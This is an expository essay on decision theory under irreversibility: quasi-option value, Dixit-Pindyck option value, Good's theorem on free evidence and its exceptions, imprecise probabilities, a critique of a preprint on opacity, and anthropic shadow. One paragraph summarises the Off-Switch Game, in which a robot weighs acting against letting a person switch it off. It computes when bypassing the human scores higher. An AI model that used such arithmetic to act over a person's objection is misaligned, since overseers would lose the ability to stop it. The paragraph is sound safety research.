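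V*(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + max E[B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ)],

where E is the average weighted by probability and max means that he makes the best choice of d₂ still open to him. Now suppose that he will learn θ at the start of the second period, whatever he does in the first. He can fit d₂ to the facts, and the value becomes

V̂(d₁) = B₁(d₁) + E[max B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ)].

The formulas differ only in the order of E and max. In the first, the planner averages over the possibilities and then chooses. In the second, he chooses separately for each thing he might learn and then averages over the results.

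If he develops the land immediately, he has no second choice to make, so V̂(1) = V*(1). Learning can only add to the value of waiting, and the amount it adds is the quasi-option value:

quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V*(0).

The value of learning θ is never negative, because a planner who learns θ can still do what he would have done without knowing it, and will do something else only if it is better. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the statistician I. J. Good used the same reasoning in his theorem about free evidence.

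The formulas favour learning even if the planner does not dislike risk, for example if he is indifferent between a certain 10 units and an even chance of 0 or 20. That is one difference from an older idea that economists already called option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that the older value depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative, and that he and Arrow added "quasi" to distinguish the two.

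### Waiting in the release example

In the release example, d₁ = 1 means releasing the organism now, and θ is whether it is harmless or dangerous. The second period stands for the whole future after the first, so a dangerous organism causes the loss of 150 in that period whether the government releases it early or late. Releasing now is worth 4, as before.

If the government waits and learns nothing, it faces the same odds in the second period. Releasing the organism then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6. The government would therefore not release it, and V*(0) = 0.

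Suppose instead that a perfect test in a sealed greenhouse will reveal before the second period whether the organism is dangerous. The government will release a harmless organism, for a benefit of 10, and destroy a dangerous one. Waiting is then worth

V̂(0) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The quasi-option value is 9 − 0 = 9, and the best choice changes from releasing to waiting. By waiting, the government gives up a certain benefit of 10 in the first period but avoids a one-in-ten chance of losing 150. Avoiding that chance is worth 15 on average, so waiting yields an average net gain of 5. A government that cares only about averages should therefore wait, and one that fears catastrophe has a further reason to do so, because the test removes the chance of losing 140.

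An irreversible act can still be the right one, as Arrow and Fisher pointed out. If *p* is again the probability that the organism is dangerous, releasing now is worth 20 − 160*p* and waiting for the perfect test is worth 10 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is better when *p* is above about 0.067. Without the test, the government would have released the organism at any *p* below 0.125. But if *p* is 0.05, it should release the organism immediately, because releasing is worth 12 and waiting only 9.5.

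The test can also keep a good project from being rejected. If *p* is 0.15, releasing the organism now is worth −4, so a government that had to decide once and for all would never release it. Waiting for the test is worth 8.5.

Real tests miss some dangers. Let *d*, without a subscript, be the detection rate, the probability that the test raises an alarm when the danger is real, and suppose for now that it never raises a false alarm. If the government releases the organism whenever it hears no alarm, waiting is worth

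0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *d*) × 150 = 15*d* − 6.

The government can also decline to release the organism, so waiting is worth the larger of 0 and 15*d* − 6, where *d* is the test's detection rate. Waiting is better than releasing now, which is worth 4 units, only if *d* is above two thirds. If the test catches half of all dangerous organisms, waiting is worth 1.5 units, so the government would do better to release immediately. If *d* is below 0.4, the test is useless, because the organism would be too dangerous to release even if the test found no danger.

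The result also has to arrive in time. If the perfect test has probability *t* of producing a result before the second period, and the government won't release the organism without one, waiting is worth 9*t*. That exceeds 4 only if *t* is above four ninths, so a minister who proposes to wait for a trial should ask how often such trials finish on schedule.

If a recall works one time in three, releasing now is worth 4 + 15 × 1/3 = 9, the same as waiting for the perfect test. Although the averages are equal, releasing with this recall leaves the government a one-in-fifteen chance of losing 140 units, which waiting for the perfect test eliminates. If the test is imperfect, waiting is worth more on average than releasing with a recall only when *d* − *r* is greater than 2/3.

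To gain the value of waiting, a decision-maker must plan to use new information as well as be willing to change his mind. A minister who decides afresh in each period on the best available evidence may release the organism now because the average outcome looks favourable today. When he reads the test result in the second period, he has no decision left to make. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, call this an open-loop feedback policy, in which the decision-maker uses new information when it arrives but never plans for it. The minister gains the 9 units only if he makes a revisable commitment at the start, deciding to wait for the test result and then act on it.

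### Quasi-option value and the value of information

The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the decision-maker sees a particular piece of evidence before choosing. In the release example, the government's best option is worth 4 without the perfect test and 9 with it, so the information is worth 5. The quasi-option value is 9 because it compares waiting for the test with waiting without learning anything, although a government without a test would not wait.

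In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann therefore call quasi-option value a conditional value of information, since it assumes that the planner does not develop the land in the first period. They also show that it is at least as large as the value of information in the whole decision. If the planner would wait with or without the prospect of learning, the two are equal. If he would develop immediately in either case, the information is worth nothing to him, but the quasi-option value may still be positive. In the remaining case, as in the release example, the prospect of learning changes his choice from developing to waiting. The quasi-option value then exceeds the value of information by the difference between the value of developing now and the value of waiting without learning, which is 4 in the example.

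On Fisher and Hanemann's definitions, option value is at least as large as the value of information. Option value is the amount by which learning raises the value of waiting, and the value of information is the amount by which it raises the value of the best available choice. Learning adds nothing to the value of developing now, so it cannot improve the best choice by more than it improves waiting. The abstract of Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) says only that option value is "bounded by" the value of information, which is easy to misread as an upper bound. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) disputes the lower bound, but it equates the value of information with Dixit and Pindyck's option value, which has a different baseline.

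The difference affects how much a government should pay for the test. If the government is free to release the organism now, it should pay at most 5 units. If a treaty already rules out a release in the first period, its only alternative to testing is to wait without learning anything, and the test is worth up to 9 units.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) suggest that analysts who work only with averages treat the quasi-option value as a tax on development. An analyst who values a release at 4 would deduct the quasi-option value of 9, get −5, and correctly prefer the 0 from waiting. But an analyst who has already compared 9 with 4 would count the quasi-option value twice by adding it, because it corrects a calculation that left out the chance to learn and is not an extra benefit of wilderness like clean water or scenery.

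The correction for learning can be large. In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann use a partly invented case about a perennial wild relative of maize from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assume that preserving its habitat has only a one-in-four chance of ever bringing a benefit, and that the expected future benefits are 3.1 billion dollars from development and 0.76 billion from preservation. A planner who ignored learning would develop the land for any immediate advantage, while one who accounted for it would do so only if that advantage exceeded 328 million dollars.

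Estimates from real cases are scarce. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, cites a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. They found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of the lost chance to learn was more than 75 per cent of what respondents would pay on average for improvements. That sample is small, and the two studies measure different things, so they give little idea of how large the effect usually is.

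### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a firm can spend 1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

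If the firm builds now, it gains 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = 600 on average. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected gain in today's money is 772.7. Dixit and Pindyck subtract the best the firm could do if it had to build now or never, which is 600, to get an option value of 172.7. A firm that had to wait a year without learning the price would expect to gain 545.5. Learning adds 227.3 to that, and this larger figure is the quasi-option value.

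Fisher argued in 1997 that the two option values are equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reports that Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not, and works out the difference. Fisher's proof fails in the release example because its last step works only if waiting is the best choice with or without learning, and a government that could not learn would release the organism now.

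Traeger adds a third quantity, the simple option value, which is the gain from being able to act later even if one learns nothing in the meantime. His rule is to act now only if the advantage of acting now over never acting exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. The table applies this rule to the release example with the perfect test, at the original probability of danger and at a lower one.

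| | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| release now | 4 | 12 |
| wait and learn | 9 | 9.5 |
| wait without learning | 0 | 2 |
| never release | 0 | 0 |
| quasi-option value | 9 | 7.5 |
| simple option value | 0 | 2 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 5 | 0 |
| best choice | wait | release now |

In the second column, the quasi-option value is 7.5 even though waiting is a mistake. Learning would make waiting much better, but releasing would still be the better choice. Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero because it measures only what the government could gain by waiting. Traeger therefore considers their value the more straightforward guide to a decision, and the quasi-option value more useful for seeing how much of the advantage comes from learning.

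Authors do not use the names consistently. The OECD chapter, for example, eventually defines quasi-option value as how much more waiting is worth than the better of two alternatives, developing now or preserving for ever. In the release example that is 5, the same as Dixit and Pindyck's figure.

### A formal definition of flexibility

Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, define the value of flexibility for any decision that someone makes in two stages. A person first makes a commitment *c*. Evidence *e* then arrives about some unknown fact X, and she makes a second choice *r*, which may revise the first. The result has value *v*(*c*, *r*, X). The flexibility value of the commitment *c* is

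F(*c*) = E[max over *r* of E(*v*(*c*, *r*, X) given *e*)] − max over all *c* and *r* of E(*v*(*c*, *r*, X)).

The first term is what she can expect from *c* if she chooses *r* after seeing the evidence. The second is the most she could expect from any fixed plan that ignores the evidence.

In their example, a party host thinks there is a 0.7 probability of sunshine. He values an outdoor party at 100 dollars in sunshine and nothing in rain, so his best fixed plan is to hold it outdoors, which is worth 70 dollars on average. He could instead set up on the porch, buy a forecast that is right nine times in ten, and move everything outdoors or indoors depending on what it predicts. The forecast and the move would cost 6 dollars in total. After that cost, this plan is worth about 73 dollars, so its flexibility value is about 3 dollars. If moving the tables cost 4 dollars more, he would do better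 to set up outdoors from the start.

Chávez and Shachter stress that being able to revise a decision is not valuable in itself. In the release example, waiting for the perfect test has a flexibility value of 9 − 4 = 5. With a test that catches only half the dangers, the value is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The government is just as free to revise its decision in the second case, but it loses more by waiting than it gains from the test.

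They also separate questions a person has thought to ask from those she hasn't. Someone ferrying passengers across a river may prepare for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, and still lose them all to an unforeseen leak. A calculation can include only the uncertainties its author has listed, and the greenhouse test covers only the hazards its designers had in mind. If the organism could be dangerous in some other way, the test's true detection rate is lower than its designers report.

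### When only acting brings information

In the model, the planner learns θ whether or not he develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning in their 1985 paper, and contrast it with dependent learning, where the act itself produces the information. For instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California. Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist Myrick Freeman, and with Miller and Lad, who had earlier pointed out that the case for waiting can fail when learning is dependent. Someone who waits then gives up the early benefits without learning anything that would improve his later decision.

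They think independent learning is often the more relevant case for the environment, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. This empirical claim will be true of only some decisions. For example, an organism may behave quite differently in a greenhouse than in a river valley.

If only a release would reveal whether the organism is dangerous, waiting is worth 0 and releasing it now is worth 4. The government would learn the truth from the release, but too late to use it.

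A good deal therefore depends on how much action it takes to learn something. Suppose the government could release the organism on a remote island, on a tenth of the full scale, and that this would bring a tenth of every gain and loss and reveal whether the organism is dangerous. A harmless organism would bring 1 unit in the first period and, after a full release, 10 in the second. A dangerous one would bring 1 and then lose 15. The island trial is worth

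0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 14 = 8.5,

which is more than twice the value of releasing everywhere now. But if a dangerous organism has probability *q* of reaching the mainland and doing its full damage there, the value falls to 8.5 − 13.5*q*. At *q* = 1/3 the trial is no better than a full release.

### When action comes in degrees

The government in the release example can only release the organism or hold it back. If a planner can instead choose how much to do, the prospect of learning may be a reason to do more of something irreversible. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some of Hanemann's conclusions have to change when many levels of development are possible.

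A hypothetical mine discharges a poison into a lake, where it stays for ever. The lake can bear either 4 or 10 tonnes in total, with equal probability, and the regulator refuses to risk going over the limit. Discharging *x* tonnes in a year earns the mine 20*x* − *x*² units, so each further tonne earns less than the last. If the regulator will learn nothing about the limit, she has to keep the total over two years to 4 tonnes, and the mine earns most by discharging 2 tonnes each year.

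Now suppose she will learn the limit before the second year. Saving part of the allowance becomes less important, because there is an even chance that the mine will have plenty left anyway. The best discharge in the first year rises from 2 tonnes to 3.5. The total never exceeds the true limit, but the regulator allows more irreversible discharge at the start because she expects to learn what the limit is.

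Larry Epstein gave a general condition in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Let J(*x*, π) be the best total value a planner can expect if she does *x* in the first period and holds beliefs π when she makes her second choice. The condition concerns how the marginal gain in J from a little more *x* varies with π.

If the marginal gain is concave in π, its average over two different beliefs is no greater than its value at the belief midway between them. Better information spreads out the beliefs the planner may hold later, which lowers the expected gain from acting now, so she should do less. If the marginal gain is convex, she should do more. If it is neither, the condition does not determine whether she should do more or less.

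In the mine example the marginal gain is convex. It stays the same as long as the regulator believes there is some chance of the lower limit, and jumps upwards if the regulator becomes certain of the higher one. For a yes-or-no choice like Arrow and Fisher's, the corresponding gain from acting now is always concave, so the prospect of learning is never a reason to develop immediately.

### When both courses are irreversible

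Waiting can also close off options. In their 1986 paper, Fisher and Hanemann consider the danger of failing to act against pollution. Even after the pollution stops, trout may never return to a damaged lake because another species has taken their place. They compare what information is worth if the planner acts with what it is worth if he does not, and the difference can favour either course.

Two invented towns illustrate both possibilities. Each has a lake that is fragile with probability 0.4, and each would lose 100 units if its trout died out. Each expects to learn next year whether its lake is fragile.

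The first town can build a treatment plant for 30 units, which it can never recover. Pollution harms its lake slowly, so a plant built next year would still save the trout. Without new information, the town would build now, since 30 is less than the expected loss of 40. But it will learn whether the lake is fragile, so it should wait and build only if it is, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 30 = 12.

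The second town rents equipment for 25 units a year and can return it at any time. Its lake would need treatment in both years, and if the lake is fragile, it would lose its trout in the first year without treatment. If the town expected to learn nothing, it would do nothing, since two years' rent is 50 and the expected loss is 40. But it will learn whether the lake is fragile before the second year, so it should rent the equipment now and keep it only if the lake is fragile. The expected cost is then 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 35, which is less than the expected loss of 40 from doing nothing. The prospect of learning is a reason for the first town to wait, but for the second to act now.

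Climate policy combines the two situations. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, but a country that replaces its coal-fired power stations cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be small. The OECD chapter adds that if warming is real, damage grows during the delay, so a calculation that counts only the money saved by waiting is incomplete.

Economists who have modelled both sides have reached different conclusions. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, report that Kolstad (1996) and Ulph and Ulph (1997) found no general effect. In their models, whether irreversibility favours caution about emissions depends on technical assumptions about the planner's preferences and how learning happens. Pindyck found that greater uncertainty about the social cost of pollution is a reason to delay spending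 on cuts.

Saphores and Carr make the amount of pollutant in the environment uncertain, rather than the cost of the damage. When that uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects, and neither dominates in general. When it is large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. Their planner is risk-averse and can cut emissions only once, so the result may not carry over to a government that can tighten its policy year by year. Still, it means that great uncertainty is not always a reason to wait for better evidence, even when that evidence will arrive by itself.

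## When more evidence does not improve the decision

In the release example, the government does better to release the organism at once than to wait for a test that catches only half the dangers, because it would lose the first period's benefits by waiting. If evidence comes immediately and costs nothing, there seems to be no reason to refuse it, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, on certain assumptions, someone who maximises expected value never has one. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in a 1931 article.

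### Good's theorem

Suppose a person has to choose one of several acts. She can choose now, or she can first learn which of several possible findings is true. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give a short version of the proof. Let f(*j*, *k*) be the probability of finding *k* multiplied by the expected value of act *j* if *k* is true. If she chooses now, she adds up f(*j*, *k*) over all the findings for each act, and takes the act with the largest total. If she learns first, she takes the best act for each finding, and her expected value is the sum of those best results:

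choosing now = maxⱼ Σₖ f(*j*, *k*)

learning first = Σₖ maxⱼ f(*j*, *k*).

Let *j*\* be the act she would choose now. Whatever she learns, she can still choose *j*\*, so for every finding *k* the largest f(*j*, *k*) is at least f(*j*\*, *k*). Adding these up over the findings gives

Σₖ maxⱼ f(*j*, *k*) ≥ Σₖ f(*j*\*, *k*) = maxⱼ Σₖ f(*j*, *k*),

which is the theorem. Learning is strictly better if there is some chance of a finding that would make her prefer another act.

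Suppose the government has to release the organism now or never, and a laboratory offers it a free test with an immediate result. The test has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, so it raises an alarm for half of all harmless organisms. The table shows the probability of each combination and what releasing the organism would then contribute to the expected value.

| Test result | Harmless | Dangerous | Contribution of releasing |
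|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.45 × 20 − 0.08 × 140 = −2.2 |
| no alarm | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.45 × 20 − 0.02 × 140 = 6.2 |

The two contributions add up to 4, the value of releasing without a test. With the test, the government can hold the organism back after an alarm and get 0 instead of −2.2, so even this poor test is worth having because it raises the expected value to 6.2. But the theorem concerns averages, and a particular government may be unlucky. There is a 45 per cent chance that the test raises an alarm about a harmless organism and people lose 20 units of benefit without avoiding any harm.

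### What the proof assumes

The theorem applies only when the evidence is free in a strict sense, meaning that the person has the same acts available after learning it and each outcome is worth as much to her as before. A delay that uses up some of the benefits breaks this condition, so the theorem does not conflict with releasing the organism before a weak greenhouse test. Information that makes an outcome less valuable also breaks it. Bradley and Steele imagine someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk, when a friend offers to name the murderer. She pays nothing for the name, but the novel is worth less to her once she knows it.

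The proof also assumes that she has one exact probability for each possibility, and that she updates by conditionalization. Conditionalization means that after learning a finding, she gives each claim the probability she previously gave it on the supposition that the finding was true. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that she must also be certain that she will update this way. If she is not certain, rationality can require her to turn down free, relevant information.

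For example, the government may fear that its minister will confuse the two test results, releasing the organism after an alarm and holding it back otherwise. That mistake would make the test worth −2.2 instead of 6.2. If the minister makes this mistake with probability *q*, accepting the test is worth 6.2 − 8.4*q*. This is less than 4, the value of releasing without the test, when *q* is above about 0.26. The government would then do better to refuse the test or have someone else read it.

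Finally, learning must not change the facts that decide how well each act turns out. An engineer who drills into an old dam to check its soundness may weaken it. A regulator who demands emergency accounts from a bank may frighten customers into withdrawing their money, causing the failure of a bank that would have survived. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false and looks for the fault in what the proof presupposes. This objection is fair against applying the theorem to every decision, but the inequality is valid when the assumptions hold.

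The same inequality explains when a machine should let a person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot designed to benefit a person but uncertain what she wants. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the act and let her decide. Suppose the act is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If she always chooses correctly, letting her decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because her choice gives the robot information it lacks. If she chooses correctly only with probability *c*, letting her decide is worth 10*c* − 4, which is better than acting only when *c* is above 0.6. The robot also gains less by deferring when it is nearly certain what she wants. The paper gives the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer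 the toddler an off switch.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Many people would refuse an even chance of winning 120 euros or losing 100, although they would gain 10 euros on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory in which such caution can be rational. To value a gamble, a person starts with its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that improvement. If the weight equals the probability, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the probability.

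In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), Buchak shows that looking for more evidence before deciding is not rational when the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gains from evidence that does not mislead.

The laboratory's free test produces such a situation if the government squares its probabilities. Without the test, releasing the organism is worth

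−140 + 0.9² × 160 = −10.4,

so the government holds it back and gets 0. Now suppose it takes the test and hears no alarm. The probability that the organism is dangerous falls to 0.02 / 0.47, or about 0.043, and releasing is worth

−140 + 0.957² × 160 ≈ 6.7.

The government would therefore release the organism. After an alarm it would hold it back. Before taking the test, it can foresee all this, and it faces a 0.02 chance of losing 140, a 0.53 chance of getting 0 and a 0.45 chance of gaining 20. The value of that prospect is

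−140 + 0.98² × 140 + 0.45² × 20 ≈ −1.5.

This is worse than 0, so the government should refuse a free test that would be worth 2.2 units to a government that decides by average outcomes.

The reason is that squaring a moderate probability reduces it much more than squaring a high one. Before the test, the government has a 45 per cent chance of a successful release, which gets a weight of only 20 per cent. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of success rises to about 96 per cent, which gets a weight of about 92 per cent. The release therefore looks bad before the test but good once the test has raised no alarm.

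This pattern violates independence, a standard principle of decision theory. Under independence, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a lottery between A and C to one with the same odds between B and C. After hearing no alarm, the government prefers releasing to holding back, but beforehand it prefers always holding back to releasing only if there is no alarm. Bradley and Steele show how a strong violation of independence leads people to pay to avoid evidence.

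One could take this as an objection to Buchak's theory, or as a reason to give up the idea that people should always accept free evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) consider this kind of caution widespread and intuitively rational. They argue that if such caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the point of view of someone who cares about accurate beliefs.

The problem depends on the quality of the test. If its detection rate stays at 0.8 but its false-alarm rate falls below about 0.41, the cautious government should accept it too. A test that catches every dangerous organism is also safe to accept, because its negative results are always correct. So Buchak's result gives a cautious person a reason to ask how often a test would wrongly reassure her and how often it would let her do something useful, but not a general reason to avoid bad news.

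### Evidence that makes probabilities less exact

A person with too little evidence to settle on a single probability might say only that the probability of a drought next year is between 0.1 and 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* introduces theories that allow for this, often by representing her opinion as a set of probabilities. On these theories, new evidence can make her opinion less exact, which philosophers call dilation.

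Suppose a person knows that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the probability *θ* that a second coin lands heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins out of her sight and tells her only whether they match. Before she hears this, her probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 0.5.

The coins match if both land heads, which has probability 0.5*θ*, or both land tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − *θ*). The total is 0.5 whatever *θ* is. So if she learns that they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes

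0.5*θ* / 0.5 = *θ*.

If she learns that they differ, it becomes 1 − *θ*. Since *θ* could be anything from 0 to 1, either answer spreads her probability from exactly 0.5 to the whole range, and she knows this in advance.

Bradley and Steele show how this can make evidence unwelcome. Two urns, X and Y, hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a person draws from. A bet on black wins 3 units or loses 1. Before learning which urn it is, the person gives black a probability of 0.5, so the bet's expected value is 1. After learning, the expected value could be anything between −1 and 3, whichever urn it is.

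Her decision now depends on her rule for choosing with a set of probabilities. Suppose she uses gamma-maximin, a worst-case rule that picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If she learns which urn it is, the bet's lowest expected value is −1, so she refuses it and gets 0. If she doesn't learn, she accepts the bet and expects 1. She would therefore pay up to 1 unit not to be told. Bradley and Steele note that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) described a similar decision problem earlier. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern likewise argue that people who use sets of probabilities are sometimes better off ignoring information that is relevant to what they want to predict.

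A more permissive rule avoids part of the problem. Under it, a person rejects an option only if another is better according to every probability in her set. Bradley and Steele compare the set to a committee. Mrs Black is certain that all the black marbles are in urn X, while Mr White is certain that they are all in Y. If Mrs Black could decide alone after learning the urn, she would bet only if it was X, a plan she thinks is worth 1.5. But she cannot control the committee, so she thinks learning the urn could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on how the committee settles the disagreement for each urn.

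If staying ignorant costs a small fee, it is worth slightly less than 1. Mrs Black can't say that learning is sure to be worse than this, because learning could be worth 1.5, but she can't say that it is sure to be better either. Every member is in the same position, because Good's theorem guarantees that each would gain, or at least not lose, by learning if the later choice were theirs alone. The permissive rule therefore always allows accepting free evidence, but it may also allow paying to avoid it.

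Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better, so they give up the principle that it is always irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. They propose instead that avoiding free evidence should never be the only acceptable choice. This retreat is reasonable for someone who accepts imprecise probabilities, but others may see it as a reason to keep to exact ones.

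The person can also avoid this problem by resolving, before she hears which urn it is, to bet on black whatever she hears. That plan is worth exactly 1 under every probability in her set, so learning would not leave her worse off. The problem arises when she leaves the choice until later, because her opinion will then be vaguer and she will apply the worst-case rule to it. The plan therefore works only if she doesn't reconsider after hearing which urn it is.

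### Kirk's argument for opacity

Good's theorem covers a person who decides alone. When several people act on the same news, the news can harm all of them. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, a preprint in economic theory, argues that irreversible failure can make more precise information dangerous by itself. He considers players who cannot observe the true state of something they depend on, such as a bank or a regime. If they become pessimistic enough, they may do something that permanently destroys it.

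Kirk's argument rests on a lemma about the probability that people survive a given number of periods. He claims that this probability is a concave function of their beliefs near the point at which they switch to destructive behaviour. More precise information spreads out their beliefs, and, as in Epstein's condition, concavity means that this lowers their average chance of survival. He concludes that they should choose to observe less precisely, which he calls opacity.

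His own definition does not support the lemma. It requires that the players' behaviour create at least some fixed positive probability of failure in the next period when their belief is just below some threshold, and none when it is just above. The probability of survival therefore jumps up at the threshold, so it is not a concave function of belief.

Suppose a bank's customers withdraw their money if they think the bank has less than a 0.6 probability of being sound. A run destroys the bank with probability 0.3, and without a run it is safe. News then raises or lowers the customers' estimate by 0.05, with equal probability.

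| Belief before the news | Belief after the news | Survival without news | Average survival with news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.57 or 0.67 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.58 | 0.53 or 0.63 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The customers in the top row would have left their money in the bank, so the news can only do harm. Those in the bottom row would have started a run anyway, and good news may stop them. If the probability of survival were concave in belief, news would not help in either case. In a sketch of the proof, Kirk argues that spreading out beliefs puts more of them in the dangerous region without raising the probability of survival above one on the safe side. His argument holds only if people start on the safe side.

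The full proof replaces the step with a probability of failure that changes continuously but has a kink at the threshold. As Kirk writes the condition, the survival curve is steeper above the threshold than below it. He takes this to mean the curve is concave, but a curve that gets steeper at a kink is convex there, so more information would raise average survival.

Reversing his inequality would give him the kink he needs. For example, the probability of survival might be 1 when the customers' belief is above 0.6 and fall by 0.02 for every 0.01 below that. The news would then lower the average probability of survival from 1 to 0.97 for customers who start at 0.62, and from 0.96 to 0.93 for those who start at 0.58. But the run in this example grows gradually with people's doubts, while his definition describes a run that starts all at once.

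The preprint's worked example is also flawed. Two players each decide whether to continue or withdraw, and collapse follows if either withdraws. Kirk calculates that collapse becomes certain as the players' signals become exact, even when the true state is good. But he assumes that each player withdraws only if their signal is below a cut-off, and that cut-off is below the true value. As the noise disappears, the probability of such a signal, and therefore of collapse, falls to zero.

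It is an equilibrium for both players always to continue, however precise their signals are. If each expects the other to do so, neither can gain by withdrawing, because withdrawing gives a payoff of zero and continuing gives at least zero. This contradicts his further claim that no equilibrium avoids collapse when the players have the most precise signals available.

With these corrections, a narrower claim still holds. More precise information can raise the chance of collapse when people would not act given what they now believe, but bad news could lead them to act, and their action would cause an irreversible failure. A sound bank surrounded by rumours meets these conditions, but a bank already facing a run does not, so its manager would be wrong to cite the preprint as a reason for keeping the accounts secret.

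A single decision-maker can also increase the chance of catastrophe by learning more, even if she makes no mistake. The government in the release example acts when it is optimistic, so good news triggers the irreversible step. The next table shows the effect of the laboratory's free test on a government that decides by averages, at two starting probabilities of danger.

| | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.15 |
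|---|---|---|
| choice without the test | release | hold back |
| chance of catastrophe without the test | 10% | 0% |
| chance of catastrophe with the test | 2% | 3% |
| expected value without the test | 4 | 0 |
| expected value with the test | 6.2 | 4.3 |

At *p* = 0.15, the test leads the government to release some organisms it would otherwise have held back, and a few of them are dangerous. The expected value still rises, as Good's theorem requires, but the theorem does not cover the chance of survival. A government that cares about both should calculate both before it accepts a test.

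### Records that only survivors can read

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that catastrophes look rarer than they are when few people survive them.

Imagine a thousand similar planets. A certain kind of catastrophe strikes half of them, and one in ten of the stricken populations survives. That leaves 500 populations whose planets escaped and 50 that lived through the catastrophe. If all 550 consult their records, only 50 of them, or about 9 per cent, find a catastrophe in their past, although the true rate was 50 per cent. In general, if a catastrophe has probability *P* and people survive it with probability *Q*, the proportion of surviving populations that find one in their records is

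*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

When *Q* is 1, this value equals *P*, and the record is accurate. As *Q* approaches 0, the value also approaches 0, however large *P* is. The distortion is therefore worst for the catastrophes that people most need to know about.

Critics reply that survival is itself evidence. Suppose a patient takes a pill every night, and she initially thinks it equally likely that the pill is harmless or that each dose has an even chance of killing her in her sleep. After ten nights she is still alive. She could not have observed her own death, but she would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving if the pill were dangerous, so she has very good reason to think it harmless.

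The same reasoning applies to a clean historical record. The probability that a population survives and finds no catastrophe in its past is 1 − *P*, whether or not the catastrophe would have been fatal. Someone who counts her survival as part of the evidence can therefore treat the clean record like any other, without correcting for a shadow. Someone who takes survival for granted has to divide by the probability of surviving, which gives

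(1 − *P*) / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If nobody could survive the catastrophe, this equals 1 for any *P* below 1, and the clean record tells her nothing about the danger.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as something that might not have happened. The patient clearly may, because she was alive before she took the first pill and ran the risk. People who lived through the nuclear crises of the twentieth century are in a similar position. The analogy is weaker for an asteroid impact that would have prevented humans from evolving, since nobody was there beforehand to be at risk. That case remains open because philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists.

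Some evidence avoids the problem. Craters on the Moon record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived similar ones, so astronomers can use them to check the Earth's own record. An engineer can also estimate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of separate parts, which she can test without risking everyone's life.

Even without any distortion, a clean record is weak evidence about the probability of rare events. If the chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent per century, the probability of twenty centuries without one is about 82 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the probability is about 98 per cent. The record favours the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, although the two figures differ tenfold. For a new technology, which may have a record of only a few years, the length of the record usually matters more than survivorship bias.

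## Choosing a rule when a mistake would be final

Sometimes a decision can't wait for better evidence. Suppose the government must decide this year whether to release the organism or never release it. No test is expected, and the organism can't be recalled once it is released. The right choice then depends on which decision rule the government follows.

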